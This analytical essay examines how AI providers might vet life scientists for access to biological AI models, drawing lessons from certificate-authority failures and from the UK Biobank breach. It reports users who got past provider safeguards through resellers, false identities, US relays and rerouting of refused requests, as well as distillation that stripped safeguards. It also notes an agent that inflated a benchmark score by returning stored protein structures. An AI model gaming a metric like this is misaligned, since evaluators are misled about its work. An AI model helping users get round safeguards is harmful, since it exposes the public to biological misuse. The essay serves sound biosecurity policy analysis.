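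Anthropic screens requests with a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects protected biology topics. If it detects one, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead of Fable 5. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the classifier caught almost every biology question, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had chosen a crude filter because building a precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. This mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

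A better classifier can avoid mistaking a question about a blood test for a threat, but it can do much less to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker when both send the same request. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that this problem is worse in biology than in other fields. Software can compare a genetic or protein sequence with those of known pathogens, but a new design may resemble none of them, and in the authors' view nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether the product would cause disease. They conclude that providers should also consider whether they trust the person making the request.

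Scientists whom no provider has vetted miss out on substantial research help. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's Mythos 5.1 model designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and it routes life-science research requests to the older Opus models.

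### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's basic route, Trusted Access for Biology, gives organisations access to its mainline models for legitimate work in the life sciences. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI can demand further documents before approval and at any time afterwards. Permitted uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching.

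The applicant also ticks statements about the organisation's internal controls. These cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. If someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body legally barred from accepting this. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion.

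Comodo, too, relied on a ticked box to confirm that its partners had checked an application. OpenAI has more assurance because it can ask for evidence and its customers face contractual penalties. But it still depends on the employer to notice if a scientist abuses the access or someone steals a login. In practice, the employer is already a delegated vetter, an organisation that checks and supervises scientists on someone else's behalf.

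OpenAI requires a separate application for access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. It launched the model in April 2026 for vetted companies, including Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. On 11 September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Companies need a business agreement with OpenAI before they can request access, and a subscription alone does not grant it, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Academic laboratories can apply through a plan for US universities, which has its own eligibility and verification requirements.

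OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another arrangement, for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety, security controls and intended use. Its models give accepted institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. The models still refuse requests associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

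Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The programme gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards but leaves all other safeguards unchanged. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists worldwide 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biology and chemistry researchers could use only Opus-class models while the company was still setting up the programme with the government.

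The first participants had joined by September, when only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. By late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited life-science researchers to apply for the successor model through the programme. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to monitor safety, although some customers can store them on their own infrastructure.

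Government restrictions limit what a shared vetting body could achieve, because a provider may have to refuse a scientist even if the body attests that the scientist is genuine. Earlier in 2026, export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A better reference would not have exempted a laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo from such a restriction.

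A laboratory that wants GPT-Rosalind and Mythos 5.2 has to apply to each company separately. Each company sets its own conditions and makes its own decision, and it has to review the laboratory even if the other company has already done so carefully. Applying twice is tedious but manageable for Moderna, while a six-person laboratory with no compliance department may have nobody to name as its lead on insider threats.

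### Four levels of risk, and the checks for each

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a common scale for such decisions. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It covers AI tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, rather than general-purpose chatbots, but the question of who should get access is the same for both.

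The framework sorts tools into four levels by how much they could contribute to misuse. A developer should consider a higher level if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or makes predictions across a wide range of organisms. The table gives an example for each level and shows who may use such a tool.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
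|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
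| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

From level 2 upwards, users who run the tool on the developer's servers face checks one step lighter than users who take a copy. The developer can monitor use on its own servers, notice an unusual number or pattern of requests, and cut someone off. Someone with a full copy can remove the safeguards, train the model further and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. Google DeepMind already makes a similar distinction with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation may download the model.

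The developer adds checks as the risk rises. For an "identifiable, legitimate user", the developer automatically confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group, such as an institutional email address. If the user also needs a reason for access, the developer verifies the user's identity more firmly with a video call or an official identity document, and looks for publications, conference appearances or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer also examines plans and funding documents, or contacts a colleague at the institution who knows the work.

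An institutional email address is weak evidence because it shows only that the applicant controls a mailbox. CERT/CC has warned about a similar weakness in certificates that anyone with the right email address could obtain. Publications are harder to fake, but they show what a scientist has done, and the provider needs to know what the scientist will do next. Project plans come closest to showing that, but they take the longest to check. Carter and Butchello based the framework on 21 interviews, a workshop and written comments, so it records what informed people consider reasonable but does not test whether these checks would stop an impostor.

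Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those synthetic DNA companies often apply to orders resembling a pathogen or toxin. Those companies may ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, who is responsible for the safe handling of dangerous organisms. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks because an AI tool provides only information, and the user still has to do the laboratory work. They note that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

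Carter and Butchello worry that such checks exclude legitimate scientists, because common measures of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. A biologist at a young institute in Ghana may have no famous employer, few publications in well-known journals and an email address from a commercial provider, yet be doing essential work on a local outbreak. Their framework therefore lets developers accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than software alone, to judge what applicants submit.

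But human judgement takes time, and many developers of biological tools are university groups with little money and high staff turnover. Even level 2's simple registration could be hard for them to maintain for years, and levels 3 and 4 would need more resources. Carter and Butchello recommend platforms that manage access for many tools, which they expect to be more efficient and consistent. Microsoft has taken a small step in this direction. For a study of how AI-designed sequences might evade DNA order screening, it worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a separate organisation, on tiered access to the riskier data and tools.

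### Institutions that vouch for their own scientists

Feldman and colleagues would leave most of the vetting to the places where scientists work. They model this on the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

Suppose a virologist wants to use a model that designs genomes. The virologist applies through their university, which confirms their identity and role, judges whether the proposed work is legitimate, and vouches for them to the AI provider. The provider keeps its own list of institutions it trusts to vouch for applicants. If the university is on the list, the virologist gets access.

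Each provider decides what an institution must show to get onto its list. It might look for a biosafety committee, government-funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a clean compliance record. It would ask for more if the model is more dangerous, so a university could qualify for a small protein model but not for a genome designer. Providers would also refuse anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

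The provider continues to monitor users after granting them access. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a model that produces sequences resembling viral proteins. If the user had declared work on an influenza vaccine, a reviewer would confirm this and let the work continue. If the user had declared research on mitochondrial genomes, the mismatch would lead to a closer investigation. The provider would also look for patterns that build up over months, and a person, not software, would decide whether to suspend a user.

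A scientist who breaks the rules loses access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such people can lose access for everyone there. Feldman and colleagues expect this threat to keep institutions careful. They think the scheme could start at once, without new laws, because universities already vet their hires and review hazardous experiments.

A university hires a biologist for competence, and its biosafety committee reviews laboratory work. Neither process was built to judge what someone might do with a design program at a desk. The university also has a reason to approve its own researchers, since they compete with others who have the same tools. If one person's misuse could end access for everyone at the university, that threat could discourage it from reporting the misuse. Mozilla faced the same problem when it considered punishing Comodo, which had reported its own failure.

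Independent scientists would need a sponsoring institution, which could vet a visiting scholar or outside collaborator and take responsibility for their actions. Feldman and colleagues add that a refusal to sponsor someone would itself signal risk. It might, but institutions also refuse people they don't know or don't have time to do the paperwork for, so a provider that treated every refusal as a warning would count some scientists' lack of connections as evidence of danger.

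The two proposals disagree about whom the system should serve. Feldman and colleagues see little reason to give people with no institution and no part in advanced research independent access to tools that could design a pandemic agent. Carter and Butchello want any researcher with a legitimate use to have access, whatever their circumstances. Both positions are reasonable in most cases, but they lead to different results for a competent scientist at an institution that no provider has heard of, whom neither a list of trusted universities nor a quick credential check will identify.

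### One review that many services accept

KYR-Bio, a hackathon prototype, takes the other approach. A human reviewer examines a scientist once and issues a researcher credential, a digitally signed statement of what the scientist may access. The scientist can then show it to any participating service, which checks the signature instead of repeating the review. A prototype like this can show that software is able to issue and check such a credential, but not that the reviewers would judge applicants well or that competing companies would accept the result.

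A shared body could save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 institutions deal with four AI providers. If every provider assesses every institution, they make 4,000 assessments. If a shared body assesses the institutions and each provider assesses only the body, the total is 1,004. The shared body could spend twice as long on each institution, and the total work would still be about half as much. The extra time would matter most to the young institute in Ghana. Its researchers need someone to telephone a colleague or read a local journal, and four companies are unlikely to do that separately for one small customer. A small AI developer that could not afford a vetting department would also benefit.

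The best argument on the other side comes from Feldman and colleagues, who hold that their scheme works because it spreads responsibility. Only the institution knows the scientist, and only the provider sees what the scientist does with the model. Each provider keeps its own list of institutions, so one provider's mistake about an institution does not bind the others.

How much this independence protects depends on whether an impostor needs access to one provider or to all of them. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of accepting a skilled impostor, who applies to four providers that review applicants independently. The chance that at least one accepts the impostor is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, but the chance that all four do is less than one in 100,000. With one shared review of the same quality, the impostor has a 5% chance of getting into all four and otherwise gets into none.

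If one model is enough to cause the harm, a shared review is much safer than separate ones. If each additional model adds the same amount of harm, the two arrangements are equal on average, because the impostor can expect to get into 0.2 models either way. Separate reviews do better only if harm rises faster than the number of models, for example because the impostor needs several at once. For weapons, one model seems more likely to be enough, because the strongest probably offers most of the help that all of them could give together. The difference between the arrangements shrinks if the separate reviews are alike, and disappears if the same forged papers would deceive every reviewer. The calculation also assumes that the impostor has to get past a reviewer. Someone who controlled the shared body's signing system, as the intruder controlled DigiNotar's, could admit any number of people to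 every service.

The proposals are partly compatible. A provider that accepted a shared credential could still monitor its users, refuse requests about weapons and close accounts. Feldman and colleagues' scheme also has a shared element, because they want providers to exchange lists of people and institutions they have excluded.

A shared credential would, however, have to show more than that a scientist had been vetted. In the example of the influenza vaccine and the mitochondrial genomes, the provider could tell the innocent user from the suspicious one only because it knew what each had declared. If the credential left out the scientist's purpose, every provider would have to ask for it again, and some of the repeated paperwork would return. If it included a detailed project plan, every service that checked it would learn about unpublished and perhaps commercially valuable research. A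 general description, such as "vaccine research on respiratory viruses", would be a compromise, although an attacker with some knowledge of the field could make requests that fit it for a long time.

### A working example from DNA orders

The closest working example comes from companies that make DNA to order. They can use a system called SecureDNA to compare each order with a list of hazardous sequences. Some scientists need these sequences, for instance to develop a test or a vaccine, so SecureDNA gives them exemption tokens to keep the screening from automatically blocking their orders.

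When a biosafety officer approves a researcher to order particular listed sequences, the researcher receives a signed token recording the approval and submits it with the order. The screening system follows the token's chain of signatures, much as a browser does with a certificate, up to a root key that a single foundation holds. If every signature is valid and the token covers the sequence, the system accepts the exemption. The sellers that Carter and Butchello describe instead ask for a biosafety officer's signature on a document. The token lets a machine check the officer's approval, and the seller does not need to know the officer.

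SecureDNA combines features of both designs. Someone at or near the scientist's institution makes the judgement, as Feldman and colleagues want, and many companies can accept the result, as KYR-Bio's designers want. The token permits only a named kind of order. An AI provider would find it harder to write an equally precise permission, because access to a model lets a scientist ask about almost anything in a field.

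In 2025 Sherman and colleagues published a security analysis of SecureDNA's certificates, key management and communication protocols. Their main finding was that a protocol meant to let two computers confirm each other's identity worked in only one direction, though they did not break the underlying cryptography. They proposed a stronger protocol, which SecureDNA adopted in a later software release.

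The repair made it harder for one machine to pose as another, but just as much still depends on the single root. A company that accepts the tokens relies on the foundation to guard the root key and choose carefully whom it authorises. It also relies on biosafety officers it has never met, and no cryptographic check can show whether an officer read the researcher's application before approving it.

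## Where does the comparison with certificates hold, and where does it break?

Like a certificate authority, a vetting body would check applicants, sign statements about them and depend on other organisations to accept its signature. The table matches the roles in the two systems.

| On the web | In vetting scientists | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Vetting body | Well: both check applicants and sign the result |
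| Registration authority | Delegated vetter, such as a university | Well: both check applicants on the issuer's behalf |
| Browser | AI provider | Partly: the provider also owns and sells what the credential unlocks |
| Website owner | Scientist | Badly: a false certificate harms the owner, but the scientist may be the attacker |
| Misled visitor | The public | Badly: the visitor takes part in the connection, but the public does not |

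The attacker in the Comodo case had to request certificates for names such as Google's, because a certificate for an unknown site would not have helped anyone read Google mail. Someone seeking a researcher credential can steal a real scientist's identity, but they can also invent a scientist or apply under their own name. Google found Thawte's unauthorised pre-certificate because the public logs listed it under Google's domain. Nobody would search such a log for an invented scientist, and a dishonest applicant would not report their own credential.

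The people at risk differ too. A false certificate endangers those whose traffic the attacker can intercept, which in the DigiNotar case meant mainly people in Iran. A biological weapon could harm people anywhere. But a false certificate works as soon as the attacker controls the connection, while someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to use them.

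### Why AI providers could check better than browsers

Browsers usually accept a certificate when the status server does not respond, so an attacker who controls the victim's network can block the status check. An AI provider could avoid this problem by having its own servers check each credential with the vetting body, over a connection that the applicant does not control. If the vetting body did not respond, the provider could refuse access to the restricted model and offer its ordinary one. Anthropic's classifier already does something similar when it passes a biology question from Fable 5 to Opus 5. A scientist might lose an afternoon's work but would still have the ordinary model, whereas browser users would have no fallback if every failed check blocked a page.

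The number of checks would also be manageable. If 100,000 scientists each started 20 sessions a day, the vetting body would answer two million queries a day. Let's Encrypt's status server handled more than 5,000 times that many at its peak.

A provider could also cancel access quickly. When browser makers blocked eMudhra's certificates, programs such as curl stayed exposed until their makers released updates. An AI provider could change a setting on its own servers, and the change would apply to every user at once, as long as the model stays on those servers.

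Even a live check depends on the vetting body's records. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for certificates the company did not know it had signed. A vetting body would need to approve only credentials that appeared in its record of completed reviews and keep that record where an intruder in the signing system could not alter it.

A single issuer would remove another weakness of the web, where any of hundreds of authorities can sign for any site. If each authority has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure each year, the chance that at least one of 100 fails is about 9.5%, so a single vetting body with the same 0.1% chance would be far safer. But the body could lose this advantage by delegating. If it let 1,000 universities approve applicants without reviewing those approvals, and each university had the same 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,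 or about 63%. The body could limit the damage by letting each university vouch only for its own researchers.

Unlike a certificate authority, which cannot see what happens on a website after it issues the certificate, an AI provider can see what a scientist asks its model, compare the requests with the declared research, and keep its own filters on. Checking requests against the declared research is harder if the provider does not keep them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it temporarily let eligible customers use the model with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of their conversations, until it could offer a system that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls. The filters are a limited protection too, because the purpose of a researcher credential is to loosen them. They would be weakest for the people the vetting body had admitted,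 including any it had admitted by mistake.

### What makes a vetting body more dangerous

A certificate authority can test within seconds whether an applicant controls a website, but no similar test exists for a scientist's intentions. A vetting body can confirm a name, a job and a list of publications, but AI providers would also take its credential to mean that the scientist has good intentions. Those intentions could change soon after the review.

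The scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head and later defected, described scientists who learned the real aim only after they were promoted to an inner circle. Such people could have answered a reviewer's questions honestly and passed. Anthropic also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

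Revocation also achieves less for hazardous AI access than it does for certificates. DigiNotar's victims could change their passwords, but they could not take back mail the attacker had already read, and hazardous knowledge cannot be taken back either. Anthropic's misuse report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude, the company's AI model, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. A live check on a credential can stop further answers but cannot undo earlier ones, so an impostor who needed only a few good answers could succeed before anyone noticed.

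A single issuer would also have no substitute. DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates from another company, and Symantec's customers moved to DigiCert. If one body issued every researcher credential, a provider that stopped trusting it would have to vet scientists itself or turn them away. Providers might therefore tolerate poor work for even longer than browser makers tolerated it from Symantec. A scientist whom the body wrongly refused could not apply elsewhere and would be shut out of every provider that relied on it.

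### The scientists Anthropic blocked in 2026

Anthropic's misuse report, published in September 2026, included five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that the company thought could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not describe any of the scientists as vetted, and did not assert that they meant harm. Readers of the CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, might still conclude that trusted researchers had turned out to be weapon makers.

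The users had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions through resellers, accounts under false identities or relays in the United States. Most of the cases came to light in May 2026, and Anthropic was still setting up its vetting programme for life scientists in August. All five cases involved the company's generally available models, not the Mythos models that the programme was meant to give scientists access to. They are therefore not examples of correctly identified people with bad aims, because nobody had checked who the users were and their aims have not been established.

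The cases do suggest how hard it would be to judge such people. One researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Anthropic could read the messages but could not tell whether the work was meant to prevent a pandemic or could help someone start one. A reviewer at a vetting body would normally have much less information.

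Documents would be of limited help in vetting. The access framework by Carter and Butchello calls for project plans or funding papers from users of the riskiest tools. In another of Anthropic's cases, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. A researcher in a national programme to redesign toxins told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in official progress reports. A polished plan now takes little time to produce, and even a genuine one may leave out important details, so a reviewer would need to speak to people who know the work.

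Affiliation is easier to check, but it is a poor guide to danger. Anthropic grew more concerned about a proposal to alter the chikungunya virus when it saw that a military research institute would do the work. But when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A vetting body that rejected everyone at such institutions would mostly exclude harmless researchers.

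The chikungunya case is the best argument for a shared body. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists, hid its traffic behind US infrastructure and used a service with zero data retention. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and had new subscriptions under fresh identities within weeks. If several providers required a credential tied to a verified person, that person would find it harder to return after a ban or to take a refused request to another provider.

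A credential would not stop its holder from reselling access. The poxvirus application came through one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a vetted laboratory shared its login in the same way, or had it stolen, everyone using the account would be trusted as if they were the laboratory, just as Comodo trusted the attacker who used its partner's login. Providers would have to watch for signs that several people were using one scientist's account.

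Anthropic concluded that trusted access programmes were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The company runs such a programme itself. It also chose which cases to publish and withheld the names of the institutions, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. But it did report details that reflect poorly on its own controls, such as the operator's quick return.

Vetting would probably do more against amateurs than against established scientists. An amateur with no laboratory or research record would struggle to pass even a modest review, while a virologist in a state weapons programme could have excellent references. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main threat was AI lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states.

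### Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere?

The value of any gate depends on what people can get without passing through it. Suppose an attacker would succeed with probability *a* using a restricted model and *b* using the best unrestricted alternative. Keeping the attacker out lowers the chance of success by *a* − *b*. If *a* were 10% and *b* were 4%, that would be a reduction of six percentage points. If better alternatives raised *b* to 9%, the reduction would be only one point. A false credential raises the attacker's chance of success by the same *a* − *b*, so the harm it does also shrinks as alternatives improve.

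In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a test of how quickly alternatives might appear. The researchers asked coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, to rebuild three biological AI tools. The test used two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8.

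Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet access. It received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers ran every combination three times, for 72 attempts in all. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's result on one measure. The table gives the average scores for agents that had the full paper, and the cost across all attempts.

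| Tool | Already public? | Result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed tool that designs molecules | No | All four agents scored 99–101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape | Yes | Opus 5 scored 109.5%, the others 77–92% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | No clear success | $31.24 |

The agents were optimising for a single measure, so a score above 100% does not mean that the agent built a better tool. For the unnamed tool, the measure was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, which does not show that any of them would have a useful or harmful effect in the body.

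On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known protein structures from a stored list. Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, and almost none of their structures contained a beta sheet, one of the basic patterns in natural proteins. The time limit may have caused the failure, since the tool's own published training code scored zero under the same conditions.

The test provides less evidence about restricted tools than it first appears to. Two of the three tools were already public, so the agents may have remembered them from training. An automated review found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only three of the 24 at the unnamed tool. The unnamed tool was closed, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not describe it as withheld for safety. They also gave the agents the training data. Carter and Butchello treat new experimental data as a reason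 to rate a tool as higher risk, and an attacker who wanted to rebuild such a tool would first have to find or produce those data.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that reverse engineering could undermine safeguards against misuse. Withholding the code gave little protection in this test. The two downloadable models also matched the unnamed tool on its measure. No provider can withdraw a model that people have already copied. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had wanted to include the newer Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so provider filters can still slow such work. They recommend more research on controlling access to data.

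Control over data also has limits. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data before they release a model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this effective for protein models, but further training could restore what the developers left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly help users carry out that training or find other tools that get around the safeguards.

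The abilities of large general models can leak too, because competitors can train their own models on the answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, between May and July 2026, to the Chinese company Alibaba. In Anthropic's research, models trained this way could help with dangerous biological tasks even when the copied conversations contained little biology, and they lacked Claude's safeguards. Anthropic had seen no such attempts to copy Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. This is some evidence that restricting access protects a model from copying as well as from direct misuse.

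On this evidence, access checks are least useful for a small specialised tool whose methods and training data are public, and most useful for a leading general model. In Anthropic's assessment, Fable 5 could give an attacker help that was not available elsewhere, which would make *a* − *b* large for now. Downloadable models will probably narrow that difference, so a vetting body would need to regularly review which capabilities still justify a check, and stop asking scientists for paperwork when the same help is freely available.

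### The cases are famous because they failed

Comodo, DigiNotar and Symantec are well known because something went wrong. Hundreds of other authorities never became case studies, so these three failures cannot show how often a vetting body would fail. The catalogue of 379 incidents covers many more failures, but it does not include the years in which an authority did its job properly.

Studying only famous failures can make a useful safeguard look useless. Suppose 100 authorities had serious faults and auditors caught 95 of them in time. The famous failures would all come from the five that auditors didn't catch in time. DigiNotar and Symantec's partner CrossCert both passed audits, which proves that a bad issuer can pass one but not that audits are usually worthless. About 300,000 internet addresses were exposed to the false Google certificate in the DigiNotar attack, but that number is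 a poor estimate of the damage from a typical failure, because DigiNotar is famous partly for the scale of the attack.

The bias can also make failures look rarer than they are. Chrome's extra test exposed the false Google certificate, but similar attacks on other sites may have gone undetected. Anthropic's five cases have both problems, because they include only activity the company detected, and the company chose the most notable examples.

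Some conclusions do not depend on how common failures are. One case is enough to show that an attacker with a stolen partner login can defeat an issuer whose signing keys are safe, or that an issuer can lose track of what it has signed. Other conclusions follow from the system's design. If several providers accept the same credential without further checks, they all accept the vetting body's mistakes, however rare.

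Comparisons between the failures also remain partly useful. Comodo and DigiNotar both issued false certificates, but Comodo's case ended much better, most likely because Comodo could give browser makers a complete list of them and DigiNotar could not. The comparison helps show what limits the damage after a failure, but not what prevents one. It is weak evidence, since there are only two cases and the attackers may have had different opportunities.

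The certificate cases can justify inexpensive precautions more easily than expensive ones. A precaution that costs *c* a year and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth buying if the yearly chance of that loss is greater than *c*/*L*. If keeping a separate record of every credential cost $1 million a year and would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it would be worth buying if the yearly chance of that disaster were above one in 10,000. For a second, independent vetting body that cost $100 million a year and would prevent the same disaster, the chance would have to be above one in 100, and we cannot infer from three famous failures that the risk is that high.

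## What do the cases predict if a vetting body is corrupted?

A vetting body is corrupted when it issues credentials its own rules do not allow, whether because of an intruder, a dishonest employee or years of neglect. The certificate cases suggest what would follow, though only as precedents.

A breach in 2026 provides a partial test. UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and lets approved researchers study the data, without names or addresses, on an online platform. In April an outsider warned it that the data was being offered for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings that appeared to offer its data and linked them to projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. It believed nobody had bought the data. UK Biobank approves researchers, as a vetting body would, but it also controls the data they want, so it is both the issuer and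 the relying party.

### A stolen account at a delegated vetter

The Comodo attack suggests that an attacker would get a false credential through a delegated vetter instead of breaking into the vetting body. The body has one signing system and can spend heavily to protect it. Its vetters would be universities and companies with their own staff, computers and passwords, and an attacker would need an account at only one of them. After the attack, Mozilla was concerned about how much Comodo had trusted partners whose network security it did not oversee. A vetting body would also find it hard to oversee its vetters' security, because few universities would let an outside organisation run their computers.

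The UK Biobank breach fits this forecast in part. At Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a registered colleague's login, according to the project's lead researcher. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank got these explanations from the institutions and could not verify them. These logins gave access only to data, whereas a vetter's login would let a thief approve new people.

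DigiNotar's intruder attacked the issuer directly, through outdated web servers, which is evidence against the forecast that attackers will get in through outside parties that do checks for the vetting body. With one break-in of each kind, the forecast deserves only moderate confidence. It would look wrong if the first serious attacks on vetting bodies hit their own staff or servers, or if most false credentials went to people who applied in their own names and passed the review. It would not apply to a body that did all its own checking.

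The damage is more likely to stay small if the body can quickly list the false credentials. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) gave the serial numbers of all nine fraudulent certificates, so any software maker could block them. A vetting body that discovered a theft at one university could isolate that university's credentials only if each credential recorded who had approved it. Certificates from Symantec's partners carried no such record, according to Mozilla, so a browser could not tell CrossCert's certificates from Symantec's own.

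If an impostor caused serious harm using a credential that the body had cancelled within hours, that would be evidence against this forecast. This is possible because the impostor would keep whatever they had learned before the cancellation.

### Records that nobody can trust

DigiNotar's failure suggests that if an intruder can alter a vetting body's records, every credential becomes suspect and honest scientists lose access along with the impostor. Hoogstraaten and colleagues described how the intruder could have copied DigiNotar's database and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the copies, leaving records that looked untouched. For this reason, the technical standard for certificates calls for revoking everything an authority has issued, even if its compromise is only suspected.

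AI providers would face the same choice between accepting all the body's credentials, including unidentified false ones, and rejecting them all. This forecast deserves high confidence if an intruder has left providers unable to tell good credentials from bad ones, because the choice follows from that inability. How often an intruder would get that far is unknown.

The forecast would fail if providers kept accepting suspect credentials because too much research depended on them. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where Fox-IT could not examine two of DigiNotar's systems because the Dutch tax authority needed them to keep running. If AI providers made a similar exception, honest scientists would keep their access, but the impostor might keep it too.

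UK Biobank's experience shows how long a lockout can last. In April 2026 it closed its platform to every researcher at the government's request, although it had traced the listings to only a few institutions. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported a "temporary pause". Six months later, an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval to reopen it, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By December the platform was reopening in stages, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on what they could now do with the data.

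UK Biobank's *Re-opening the UKB-RAP* promised existing projects six more months to make up for the disruption caused by the closure. UK Biobank gave priority to these projects and stopped accepting applications for new ones. It hoped to accept applications again in late 2026. A vetting body that had to recheck its scientists would probably also put existing users first, so people who had not yet applied would wait longest.

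UK Biobank closed because researchers could take data about individual volunteers off the platform and it needed a way to check the files they removed, not because it had lost track of whom it had approved. The breach therefore supports the forecast that honest researchers would lose months of access, but not the forecast about unreliable records.

The British Library's experience is closer to the loss of a credential system. A cyber-attack in 2023 damaged the service its staff used to log in to outside platforms. EOSC EU Node's *Use Case The British Library* reported that the library was still restoring the service in July 2026 and expected to need about another year. The library had much else to rebuild, so a body that only issued credentials might recover faster.

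### Neglect that lasts for years

If certificate authorities are a guide, a vetting body is more likely to become careless than to be broken into. Few of the incidents that Serrano and colleagues catalogued were break-ins. Symantec's record suggests that this carelessness could last for years at a body everyone depends on, and that outsiders would be the ones to expose it.

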